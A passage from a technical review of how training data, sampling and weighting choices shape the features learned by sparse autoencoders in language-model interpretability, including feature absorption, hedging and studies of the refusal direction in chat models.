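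On the other benchmarks, more data had mixed effects. Names that a language model wrote for the latents predicted their activity on new text slightly better at 500 million training tokens than at 5 million, by 0.02 for Gemma's ReLU SAEs and 0.03 for its BatchTopK SAEs on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between 50 million and 500 million tokens was not statistically significant. A researcher who checks only reconstruction or the quality of names could therefore conclude that 50 million tokens are enough, although most latents would look different with ten times as many.

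### Random and diversity-based sampling

A researcher could choose activations more carefully instead of using more of them. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This method is meant to avoid near-duplicates and cover more of the activation space.

Random sampling gave better reconstruction at every budget. At 5 million tokens, it recovered about 0.02 more of the loss in Gemma's ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. It also generally did better on tests that switch off or change selected latents. One test removes a few latents to break a spurious association in a classifier, such as between profession and gender. Another checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. Neither method was consistently better at concentrating a concept in a single latent.

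Farthest-point sampling got better automated naming scores than random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons across all models and designs. For Gemma, the average gain was about 0.01 to 0.03. Part of the gain may come from sparsity, because the farthest-point SAEs had fewer active latents when tested. One BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million randomly chosen activations had an L0 of 80, compared with 51 for its farthest-point counterpart. Sparser SAEs in the study tended to get better naming scores and worse reconstruction even with the same sampling method, so a fair comparison would hold L0 fixed.

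Farthest-point sampling also chose unusually long activations. In Gemma, their average length was 29% above that of the whole stream at the 5-million-token budget and 19% above it at 50 million. Random sampling left the average unchanged.

Using distance to measure diversity favors long activations. Suppose the sample already contains a token with concept A at strength 1. One candidate contains A at strength 5, and another contains only a new concept, B, at strength 1 and at right angles to A. The first candidate is 4 units away and the second is 1.41, so the method picks the stronger example of A. Scaling all activations to the same length would remove this preference. Distance would then measure differences in direction, but a large difference in direction may not correspond to a concept that anyone would name.

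Farthest-point sampling raises the frequency of concepts that tend to appear in long activation vectors and lowers the frequency of those that appear in short ones. Under the allocation rule, a faint, rare concept could therefore be less likely to get a latent than it would be with random sampling. None of the benchmarks measures how many distinct concepts an SAE covers. A direct test would check whether the SAE has features for the names on fixed lists, as Templeton and colleagues did with elements and cities.

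### Variety within a category

Variety in the training data helps an SAE separate two concepts if the data includes examples of each without the other. A collection of thousands of fraud requests could still consist entirely of scams aimed at bank customers. Every example of fraud would then also be an example of banking, and the SAE would be unlikely to learn separate features for them.

Suppose the concepts fraud and banking are represented by perpendicular unit vectors. They occur together on a fraction *a* of tokens, and each occurs without the other on a fraction *b*. Suppose also that the SAE has a single latent for both, pointing midway between them.

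- On a token with both concepts, the activation has length √2, or about 1.41. The merged latent reconstructs it exactly, at a penalty of 1.41λ.
- On a token with only one of them, the merged latent takes the value 0.71. It leaves a squared error of 0.5 and adds a penalty of 0.71λ.

Averaged over the data, the merged latent costs b + 1.41λ(a + b). Two separate latents leave no error but together cost 2λ(a + b) in penalties. Replacing the merged latent with two separate ones therefore saves

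b − 0.59λ(a + b)

The second latent could also have gone to some other concept. Splitting pays only if b is greater than 0.59λ(a + b) plus whatever that latent would have saved elsewhere. (The formula ignores the slight reduction in latent values that the penalty causes.)

The SAE can also keep the merged latent and add a fraud latent that is active only when fraud occurs without banking. The merged latent then handles the remaining tokens. This saves b(0.5 − 0.29λ) compared with the merged latent alone. The table gives both savings when λ = 0.1 and the two concepts occur together on 1,000 tokens per million.

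| Tokens per million with each concept alone | Saving per million tokens from two separate latents | Saving per million tokens from keeping the merged latent and adding one for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −59 | 0 |
| 10 | −49 | 5 |
| 62 | 0 | 29 |
| 100 | 36 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 883 | 471 |

When the concepts almost always occur together, separating them increases the loss, even if latents are plentiful. At 100 tokens alone, separation reduces the loss, but the in-between arrangement reduces it more. Both reductions are smaller than the 50 per million from giving a latent to the "common, mostly covered" concept in the earlier table of invented examples. An SAE with only one latent to spare would use it for that concept and leave fraud and banking merged.

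Adding more of the same text doesn't help the SAE separate the concepts. For the row with 10 tokens of each concept alone, doubling the fraud collection gives 2,000 joint tokens per million and 20 with each concept alone, and the saving from separation falls from −49 to −98. If the researcher instead adds 500 tokens of fraud without banking and 500 of banking without fraud, the saving rises to 422. Both changes add about 1,000 tokens per million, but only the second makes the saving positive, so training favors separate features. A stock phrase that opens every harmful prompt in a dataset causes the same problem, because harmful prompts never appear without it.

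When two concepts occur on the same token, a TopK SAE with a separate latent for each uses two of its k active latents, while one with a merged latent uses only one. Splitting the merged latent reduces total reconstruction error if it removes more error on tokens with one concept than it adds by displacing other latents on tokens with both.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In the calculation, neither concept implied the other, but often one concept does imply another. For example, every word that begins with a lowercase "l" also begins with the letter L. When concepts are nested like this, the autoencoder can split the general concept into several specific latents, or learn a general latent that fails to activate on some examples of the concept.

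In feature splitting, specific latents replace a general one. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents had no single latent for words beginning with L. One latent responded to a lowercase "l" and another to a capital. The researchers detect splitting by training a simple classifier on one latent and then on two. If the second latent clearly improves the classifier, the concept is probably split. In the clear cases, it raised the F1 score by 0.05 to 0.1. F1 combines false positives and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

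The sparsity penalty explains why a general latent can become unnecessary. Suppose a token contains the general concept "begins with L" and one of two specific concepts, "lowercase" or "capital", and that all three concepts have size 1 and are at right angles. Representing the token's two concepts with separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for their combination incurs only 1.41λ. The two possible combinations cover every word beginning with L, so a general latent has nothing left to reconstruct. This kind of splitting need not mislead researchers, because they can find both latents and treat them as a group.

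Feature absorption happens when the specific latents cover only part of the general concept. The general latent remains, but it does not activate on the examples those latents cover. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, that did not activate on "short", while a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's direction contained a little of the "starts with S" direction, and it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the general latent would have.

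The researchers then checked whether the model was using this component. Setting the latent for "short" to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the information about the first letter, but a researcher looking only at the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

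An experiment with artificial data showed that nesting was the cause. The data contained four concepts with directions at right angles, one present on 25% of inputs and three on 5% each, and the SAE had four latents. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made one of the 5% concepts occur only on inputs that contained the 25% concept, without changing how often either appeared. The common concept's latent then did not activate when the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's latent pointed towards a mixture of the two.

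The paper also proves that full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting reconstruction. In the experiment, the common concept appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the rarer one on 5%. Separate latents for the two concepts give an average penalty of (0.20 + 2 × 0.05)λ = 0.30λ. With absorption, only one latent is active on the joint inputs, and the penalty falls to 0.25λ. In the proof, the absorbing latent's direction can be longer than 1. If its length were fixed at 1, as in many SAEs, the penalty would be 0.27λ, still lower than without absorption.

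Whether different data can prevent absorption depends on why the concepts are nested. The word "short" always begins with S, so no choice of text can remove that nesting. But if phishing appears in the dictionary data only in connection with banks, the nesting comes from how the data was collected, and adding examples of phishing that don't involve banks would weaken it. A few such examples may not be enough. When Chanin and colleagues let the rarer concept occur alone in 5% of its appearances, the common concept's latent rose from 0 to 0.67 on inputs containing both concepts, still short of the correct value of 1.

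More training data may make absorption worse. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the absorption score of Gemma's ReLU SAEs was on average about 0.10 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs showed no statistically significant difference. A plausible explanation for the ReLU increase is that absorption lowers the loss, so an SAE that gets closer to the minimum loss absorbs more.

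Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated concepts, that latent takes on part of the other. This effect, called feature hedging, occurs because representing both concepts imperfectly can give a lower squared error than representing one perfectly. They demonstrated it with two artificial concepts and an SAE with a single latent.

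| How the second concept occurs | What the latent represents |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first concept only |
| On 20% of inputs with the first, never without it | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| On 20% of inputs with the first, 10% of those without it | The first plus some of the second if λ is 0.001, only the first if λ is 0.1 |
| On 10% of inputs with the first, 20% of those without it | The first minus some of the second |

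A stronger sparsity penalty helped only in the third case, where mixing in some of the second concept made the latent activate on additional inputs. Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem for concepts that were merely correlated, but for nested concepts it replaced hedging with absorption.

The amount of mixing depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose the second concept never occurs without the first. If the first occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%, the direction with the lowest squared error lies about 17 degrees from the first concept. Swapping the percentages moves it to about 40 degrees away, almost midway between the two concepts.

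To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained several on Gemma-2-2B, with between 128 and 65,536 latents each. They then added 64 latents to each SAE, continued training for 250 million tokens, and trained an unmodified copy on the same tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose components that the new latents represent. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. The remainder was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero in the widest. Ordinary splitting may cause some of it, since an old latent can also move when a new one takes over part of its concept.

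Widening an SAE thus reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner subsets act as narrow SAEs and are more prone to hedging.

### When training should recover the concepts

In principle, two SAEs should learn the same features if they have enough data. Under four assumptions, Ghosh and colleagues prove this for an SAE trained on all of the activations and one trained on a fixed, randomly chosen fraction of them. As the total number of activations grows, the directions of the two SAEs converge, apart from the order of the latents.

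1. Both SAEs have the same design and minimize the same loss, with the same weight on each kind of activation.
2. As the samples grow, the average loss on each approaches the average over the whole distribution, for every possible setting of the SAE.
3. Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. All settings with the lowest loss over the whole distribution have the same encoder and decoder directions, and any clearly different set of directions has a clearly higher loss.

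The first two are reasonable for random sampling. Farthest-point sampling breaks the first, because it gives long activations extra weight.

The third assumption is doubtful because SAE training can settle in a solution that small changes don't improve. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, argue that many different solutions have equal loss and that different random seeds lead to different ones. If they are right, the fourth assumption is also doubtful. A concept arranged in a circle is a simple counterexample to the fourth. If every point on the circle is equally common, rotating all the latents around it leaves the loss unchanged, so infinitely many sets of directions are equally good.

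The theorem also doesn't specify how many tokens are enough, and two SAEs that learn the same latents may both misrepresent the concepts in the data. If fraud and banking almost always occur together, both SAEs may learn a single latent for the two. More data from the same mix would only make them learn that merged latent more consistently.

The shared directions match the underlying concepts only if the data meets further conditions. Each concept must appear often enough for the autoencoder to learn a latent for it, and it must appear many times in the sample. It must also appear apart from the others. If two concepts always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and no method that uses activations alone can distinguish them from a single concept.

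When one concept is nested within another, an SAE can fail to separate them even though the activations contain the necessary information. Examples of the general concept alone give its direction, and subtracting that direction from examples of both concepts gives the direction of the specific one. The absorption proof shows that the standard SAE loss still favours a different solution whenever the two concepts occur together at all, and more examples don't change this.

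Independent concepts are much easier to separate. If two of them each occur on a share p of tokens, then a = p² and b = p(1 − p). With λ = 0.1, separate latents have a lower loss than either of the other arrangements in the fraud and banking example when p is below about 0.89, and hardly any concept in language is that common. The SAE also needs enough latents, because narrow SAEs hedge, but not too many. With a third latent, the SAE could represent the combination of fraud and banking directly and reduce the loss by another 0.59λ on every token that contains both. At 1,000 such tokens per million, this would reduce the loss by 59 per million tokens, more than six times the saving from the rare concept in the earlier table. A very wide SAE may therefore have a latent for a frequent combination of concepts even when it already has one for each concept.

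## Training on chat, specialist or model-written text

In principle, adding a small share of specialist text to an SAE's training data can give it latents for concepts it would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this by changing the SAE's training data while keeping the model fixed. The most informative test concerns refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

### Chat and web text on the same model

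For *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model from Alibaba. Both had 32,768 latents, the same training settings and 400 million tokens of data. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and various chatbots. The team put both datasets into the model's chat format, with each Pile document as a user message.

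The table compares the two on both kinds of text. Added loss is how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations.

| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss recovered | Added loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 96.2% | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 95.1% | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 97.1% | 0.280 | 80.8% |
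| Chat | Web | 71 | 93.7% | 0.616 | 74.2% |

Each SAE reconstructs the kind of text it was trained on better than the other SAE does, and with fewer active latents. But the scores are averages over every token in only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each, so they provide little information about any particular concept.

The researchers therefore chose a target they could measure separately. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, and earlier work had found that it influences whether chat models refuse. They calculated it from 64 pairs of instructions, using the last token of each prompt. Then they passed the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the mean reconstructions. The decoder's fixed vector cancels out, which leaves

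r̂ = Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and Δᵢ is that latent's mean value on the harmful instructions minus its mean value on the harmless ones. Latents with a large positive or negative Δ contribute most to the rebuilt direction.

The chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the web SAE, and with far fewer latents. To measure this, the team ranked the latents by the absolute value of Δ, kept the top k, refitted their coefficients by linear regression and calculated the remaining error. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than a single latent from the chat SAE.

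The top-ranked latents also differed in meaning between the two SAEs. In the chat SAE, the top two activated on the formatting markers that follow a harmful request, and the third activated on the markers that follow a harmless one. The web SAE had a similar latent for harmless requests, but its top two were harder to connect with refusal. One often activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers based these interpretations on what they call shallow investigations of the examples that activated each latent most strongly.

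The web SAE did have a latent related to harm, but it often activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than at the end of a request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with 32,768 latents has too few to devote one to the instructions. The same explanation follows from the allocation rule. Kissane and colleagues also found that the chat SAE's most refusal-related latent had more influence on whether the model refused than the web SAE's did.

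The chat SAE's advantage may come partly from seeing more message endings, as well as more harmful requests. The refusal direction comes from the last token of a prompt, which is a formatting marker. Chat messages are usually much shorter than web documents, so these markers probably make up a larger share of the chat data. Training a third SAE on web text cut to the length of chat messages would separate the two effects.

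The assistant's replies seem to matter less. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE, which was trained on four times as much data.

Kissane and colleagues also found that the training text mattered more than the choice of base or chat model for capturing the chat model's refusal direction. They trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which has no chat training, using the same chat and web datasets, and tested all four SAEs on the refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed this direction more accurately than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and it had a latent closer to the direction.

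The study covers one small model and one SAE design, with one SAE per dataset. Without repeated runs, it can't show how much of the difference would remain with a different random seed or sparsity setting, though a gap of more than 32 latents to one could shrink a lot without disappearing. Researchers already use SAEs trained only on chat. For example, *At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 paper on the limits of model generalization, uses an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that the company Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

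### Specialist text, mixed in or alone

Anthropic had a similar problem with its widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which contained few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant features concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After Anthropic added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mix, the feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important feature concerned the dispersal of viral particles (*Circuits Updates*, 2024).

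The mixing arithmetic predicts this result, but the note describes it as preliminary. The note doesn't give the share of synthetic text, count the features gained or list any that the SAE lost. Synthetic text also often has a recognizable style, so a new latent could partly respond to how a language model writes about pathogens. Checking the latents on documents written by people would settle this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a negative result for SAEs on the separate question of whether such features make good harm classifiers.

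In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 50 million tokens of questions and answers and one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. Latents in the medical SAEs had names such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while the paper's examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

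However, the names of the general latents were about as accurate as those of the medical latents. A language model used the names to predict which passages would activate each latent. Its F1 scores were 0.98 for "often" and 0.94 for the articles, compared with 1.00 for mononucleosis and 0.94 for taste. The medical SAEs are better suited to studying medicine because their latents concern medicine, which these scores don't measure.

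To examine what the SAEs left out, O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the error probably still contains directions that the SAE could have learned. The map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, which suggests that the medical SAEs had captured more of the linear structure in this text. The researchers conclude from this that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires.

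That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. About 94% of the examples come from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put every example into a uniform format. Clinical notes or conversations with patients could involve concepts that rarely come up in exams. With only 49 million training tokens, most of the latents could also change with more data, judging by the results of Ghosh and colleagues. The main comparisons don't test the medical SAEs on general text, where the results of Kissane and colleagues suggest they would do worse than Gemma Scope.

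### Adapting a general SAE

Training from scratch discards whatever a general SAE has already learned. A comparison on Gemma 2B, an earlier open model from Google, tested three ways to find the features of a school or college subject, given between 1 and 10 million tokens of textbooks and a general SAE trained on web text:

- Fine-tuning continues to train the general SAE on the textbooks.
- A direct SAE is a small new SAE that learns from the textbooks alone.
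- An error SAE is a small new SAE that learns to reconstruct what the general SAE gets wrong on the textbooks. If G(x) is the general SAE's reconstruction, the error SAE's target is x − G(x), and adding the two outputs gives the full reconstruction.

Fine-tuning and the direct SAE recovered slightly more of the model's lost performance on the textbooks than the error SAE did. Someone who looked only at this measure would probably choose fine-tuning.

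The SAEs ranked differently when compared by their features. Fine-tuned latents activated on ordinary web text almost exactly as often as before, and their directions hardly changed, particularly in the encoder. The examples that activated them most strongly were the same as in the general SAE, so every latent would have kept its old label. The error SAE's latents typically activated much less often on web text than those of the other two SAEs, and were less similar to any latent in the general SAE.

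Two raters then scored features from the direct and error SAEs on how specific they were to the subject, from 0 for unrelated to 2 for strongly associated. For college mathematics, they rated 100 random features from each SAE without knowing which SAE a feature came from. The error SAE's features scored higher on average, and a similar test on biology gave the same result. The raters also marked 22 of 200 features from the error SAEs as particularly good, compared with 7 of 200 from the direct SAEs. These results come from one model and a few subjects.

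Fine-tuning can lower the error without producing new features, because small changes to existing latents are easy to make. On each token, training on the reconstruction error moves the directions of the active latents towards whatever the reconstruction is missing. Suppose the general SAE has a latent for verbs, with direction v. In physics textbooks, the activation on every verb also contains a faint physics component, so it equals v + 0.3p, where p is a unit vector at right angles to v. The verb latent alone then leaves a squared error of 0.09.

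Turning the verb latent's direction by 17 degrees, to point along v + 0.3p, removes this error and raises the sparsity penalty by only 0.04λ. Adding a separate physics latent would also remove the error but would raise the penalty by 0.3λ. Training therefore favours turning the verb latent, which still activates on verbs and still looks like a verb latent from its examples.

An error SAE can't do this because the general SAE stays fixed. On the same tokens, the error SAE's target is only 0.3p. The general SAE has already reconstructed most of the common concepts, so under the allocation rule the new latents reduce the loss more by representing what is left. But some of what is left may come from faults in the general SAE. If the general SAE has absorbed or merged two concepts, the error SAE could learn a latent that corrects the mistake and has no meaning on its own.

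Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, also fine-tuned general SAEs, but on specialist text retrieved from a large web corpus. Starting with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar passages. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when they tested the SAEs on physics text in a question-and-answer format. Training repeatedly on the original physics sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the question-and-answer text, apparently because the SAE had adapted to the layout of the papers.

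Their results don't necessarily contradict the finding that fine-tuning produces no new features. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that at least one latent's direction promotes most in the model's output. After fine-tuning on the retrieved physics text, the SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web corpus. But this measure depends on the decoder directions. In the verb example, turning the latent towards physics could bring a physics word into its top ten without changing when it activates. Better coverage therefore doesn't show that the SAE has a separate latent for each rare concept.

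Muhamed and colleagues also tried a practical task with Pythia-70M. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the SAE latents that contributed most to this mistake. On a balanced test set, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the fine-tuned one. Retraining the classifier after removing the latents raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%. When they cut both SAEs to one eighth of their width, the lowest group accuracy after retraining was 57.1% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the fine-tuned one.

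### Giving more weight to poorly reconstructed tokens

Instead of choosing specialist text, researchers can leave the text alone and change how much each token counts. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss with tilted risk:

L̃(t) = (1/t) × log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t × Lᵢ) ]

Lᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on item i in a batch of N, and the tilt t controls how much the worst cases count. As t approaches 0, the objective becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The influence of each item on a training step is

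wᵢ = exp(t × Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t × Lⱼ)

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 tokens, one token contains a rare concept that the SAE can't reconstruct and has a loss of 4.0. The other 999 have a loss of 0.2 each.

| Tilt t | Weight of the rare token | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 99% | 1.70 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 4.00 |

With a tilt of 2, the single rare token has twice as much influence as all the others combined. Giving it a latent is then much more valuable than slightly improving the common concepts.

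However, the weights depend on loss rather than rarity, so a rare concept that produces only a small error gets little extra weight, while corrupted text or an unusually long activation vector can get a lot. Tilting also can't help in batches that don't contain the concept, which is nearly all of them when the concept is very rare.

Muhamed and colleagues first tried a tilt of 1 billion on an SAE with 64 latents, trained on a tiny model of children's stories. Compared with ordinary training, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The learned directions were also more spread out, and explaining the variation among them took 40 dimensions instead of 21.

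In the physics SAEs, tilting increased the share of rare words that the latents covered, but the latents also activated more broadly. The researchers describe this as trading precision for recall. A tilted SAE is more likely to have a latent that activates on a rare concept, but that latent may also activate on several other things. This could be useful for detecting rare harmful text, but it is a drawback when counting the distinctions a model makes.

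Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations more accurately predicted which passages would activate a latent for tilted SAEs than for the SAE fine-tuned on general web text. Fine-tuning on physics without tilting gave better reconstruction but did not make these predictions more accurate. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the tilted SAEs' broader latents being easier to explain, so the higher scores are not evidence that those latents capture finer detail.

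### Text written by the model itself

The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different chatbots, and Kissane and colleagues suggested that replies from the model under study might work better. The reasoning is that text from other models could produce activations that the model rarely has when generating its own text, and an SAE would then use latents to reconstruct them.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs only on text that the model itself had generated without a prompt. They expected such SAEs to vary less between random seeds, so they trained two SAEs on each dataset and measured the share of latents in one whose directions closely matched latents in the other. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% matched with the model's own text, 23% with text from the smaller Pythia-1.4B, and between 13% and 22% with three collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, though,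 the model's own text gave no more matches than two of the three instruction collections.

Ordinary web text usually did at least as well as the model's own text. The model's own text gave the lowest match rate of the three datasets tested for four of five other models, and the second-highest for the fifth, GPT-2. With Llama 3.2 3B, 18% of latents matched when the model's own text was used, compared with 22% for each of the two web collections. Cho and colleagues think the web collections were varied enough to cover what these models had learned.

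The generated text may have been too narrow. In the sample from Gemma 2B, the first tokens of the generated passages covered only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary. Text sampled without a prompt also includes rare concepts only about as often as the model happens to produce them. A chat model that refuses harmful requests would presumably produce many refusals and little harmful text, so a dictionary trained only on its replies could miss concepts that the model represents when processing other people's writing.

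On other measures, SAEs trained on the model's own text looked better. Simple classifiers that used their output performed best in 12 of 18 comparisons. These SAEs also had fewer "fake features" in five of seven models. The two exceptions were both Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, one of the web collections in the comparison. Cho and colleagues count a latent as fake if it activates on more than 10% of randomly generated input. This definition picks out latents that are active very often, some of which may represent something real, such as nonsense text.

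*Gemma Scope 2* is Google DeepMind's current public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first trained SAEs on the kind of text used to train the base models, then fine-tuned a copy of each SAE for the matching chat model. The fine-tuning prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open collection, and the Gemma models wrote the replies.

Starting from a general SAE saves computation and keeps the two versions similar enough to compare latent by latent. But if fine-tuning behaves as it did on Gemma 2B, concepts that matter only in chat may alter the directions of existing latents without getting latents of their own. In that case, a researcher who finds nearly the same features in both versions can't conclude that chat training added nothing to the model.

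### Averaging over a turn

All these SAEs learn from one token at a time. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, changed the unit instead of the text. They averaged the activations over each turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the assistant, and trained an SAE on the averages. For a turn of T tokens, the SAE's input is

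x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ

The data was again LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaging turned 266 million tokens into 1.58 million examples, or about 168 tokens per example.

Averaging each turn's activations into one training example changes which concepts are most useful for a latent to represent. Suppose one concept adds a vector of length 0.3 to every token in a turn of 168 tokens, while another adds a vector of length 5 to a single token. In the average, the first concept still has length 0.3, but the second shrinks to 0.03, so reconstructing the first removes about 100 times as much squared error. In per-token training, reconstructing the second removes more squared error over the whole turn (25 against 15). Averaging also makes concepts found in short messages relatively more common, because every turn contributes one example, whereas in per-token training a turn of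 1,000 tokens contributes 100 times as many examples as a turn of 10 tokens.

In one example, the assistant claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents related to wrong answers to number puzzles, whereas an ordinary SAE's most active latents related to digits and arithmetic. The researchers hand-picked this example because it showed the contrast well.

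Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a broader comparison of turn-averaged and per-token features, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It chose the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it was correct 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token ones. Averaging removes most of the specific words and phrases that identify a text.

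The naming procedure may account for some of the preference, but it can't explain all of it. The language model that named the latents received whole turns with one activation value each for turn-averaged latents, and text with individual tokens marked for per-token latents. Marking individual tokens makes narrower names more likely. But Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half the latents must reconstruct the turn average on their own and the full set must reconstruct each token. This SAE also had a latent for wrong answers to puzzles, even though they named its latents with the per-token procedure.

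The next table gives the squared error of the three SAEs as a fraction of the activations' squared length. An SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than returning zero would. The nested SAE comes close to the specialist on both tasks, although in the examples it missed some of the high-level features that the turn-averaged SAE found.

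### Detail and general coverage

A specialist SAE's losses are easy to overlook because researchers usually test it on its own subject. Kissane and colleagues tested both SAEs on both kinds of text, which makes a rough comparison possible. On chat, the chat SAE's added loss was 0.112 lower than the web SAE's. On web text, it was 0.336 higher. If a share q of the text under study is chat, the chat SAE has the lower added loss overall only when

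0.112q > 0.336(1 − q)

which means q has to be above 75%. An analysis of ordinary chat conversations would pass this threshold, while a study of a chat model that spends half its time reading web pages would not. The figure applies to this pair of SAEs and to average reconstruction. Someone interested only in refusal would choose the chat SAE at a much lower share, because a single latent does the work of more than 32.

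Before this experiment, Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task. They now consider that much less likely, but suggest that a very wide SAE trained on varied data might still work. OpenAI took a similar route in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its SAE for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen SAEs. OpenAI trained it only on documents like those used to train the base model, then applied it to chat conversations. The frequency results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that this width makes up for much of the rarity of chat concepts in general text, but is not enough for concepts as rare as the biology concepts Anthropic looked for.

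Mixing a little specialist text into general data avoids the worst of the tradeoff, because most general concepts should keep their latents. The Gemma 2B comparison didn't include mixing, and Anthropic's note didn't measure general coverage, so the evidence for preferring mixing to an error SAE is still mostly arithmetic. One clear advantage of an error SAE is that it leaves the general SAE unchanged.

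Very narrow data can also be a problem. In the comments on the study by Kissane and colleagues, a reader asked what would happen to an SAE trained only on examples of refusal. The reply was a guess that it would split features to an inconvenient degree, because an SAE with few concepts to learn can use its spare latents for particular combinations of them. A dictionary with fewer latents might prevent this. At the usual size, an SAE trained only on fraud requests could fill up with latents for combinations of bank, victim and method, even if the model represents each of these separately.

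## How labelled examples decide which features are selected and named

Ordinary SAE training uses no labels, so labelling examples "fraud" or "harmless" affects only which latents researchers later select and how they name them. Two teams using the same SAE can report different features because their labelled examples differ.

### Selecting latents by contrast

A common way to find latents for a concept is to compare their activity on examples with and without it:

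1. Collect positive examples, such as requests for help with fraud, and negative ones, such as harmless requests.
2. Run both sets through the model and the SAE, and reduce each latent's values on an example to one number. This can be the average over tokens, the highest value or the value on the last token.
3. For each latent, subtract its mean on the negatives from its mean on the positives.
4. Rank the latents by this difference and keep those above a cut-off, or a fixed number from the top.

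The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction, applied to the model's activations instead of latent values.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used this method in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* to study refusal in Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta. They kept 75 of their SAE's 12,288 latents, those whose mean values on harmful and harmless prompts differed by more than 0.1. Of these, 25 were more active on the harmful prompts and 50 on the harmless ones.

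A cut-off like this tends to exclude latents for narrow concepts. If a latent takes the value 2 on every request about fraud and 0 on everything else, its mean on the harmful prompts exceeds 0.1 only when more than 5% of those prompts are about fraud.

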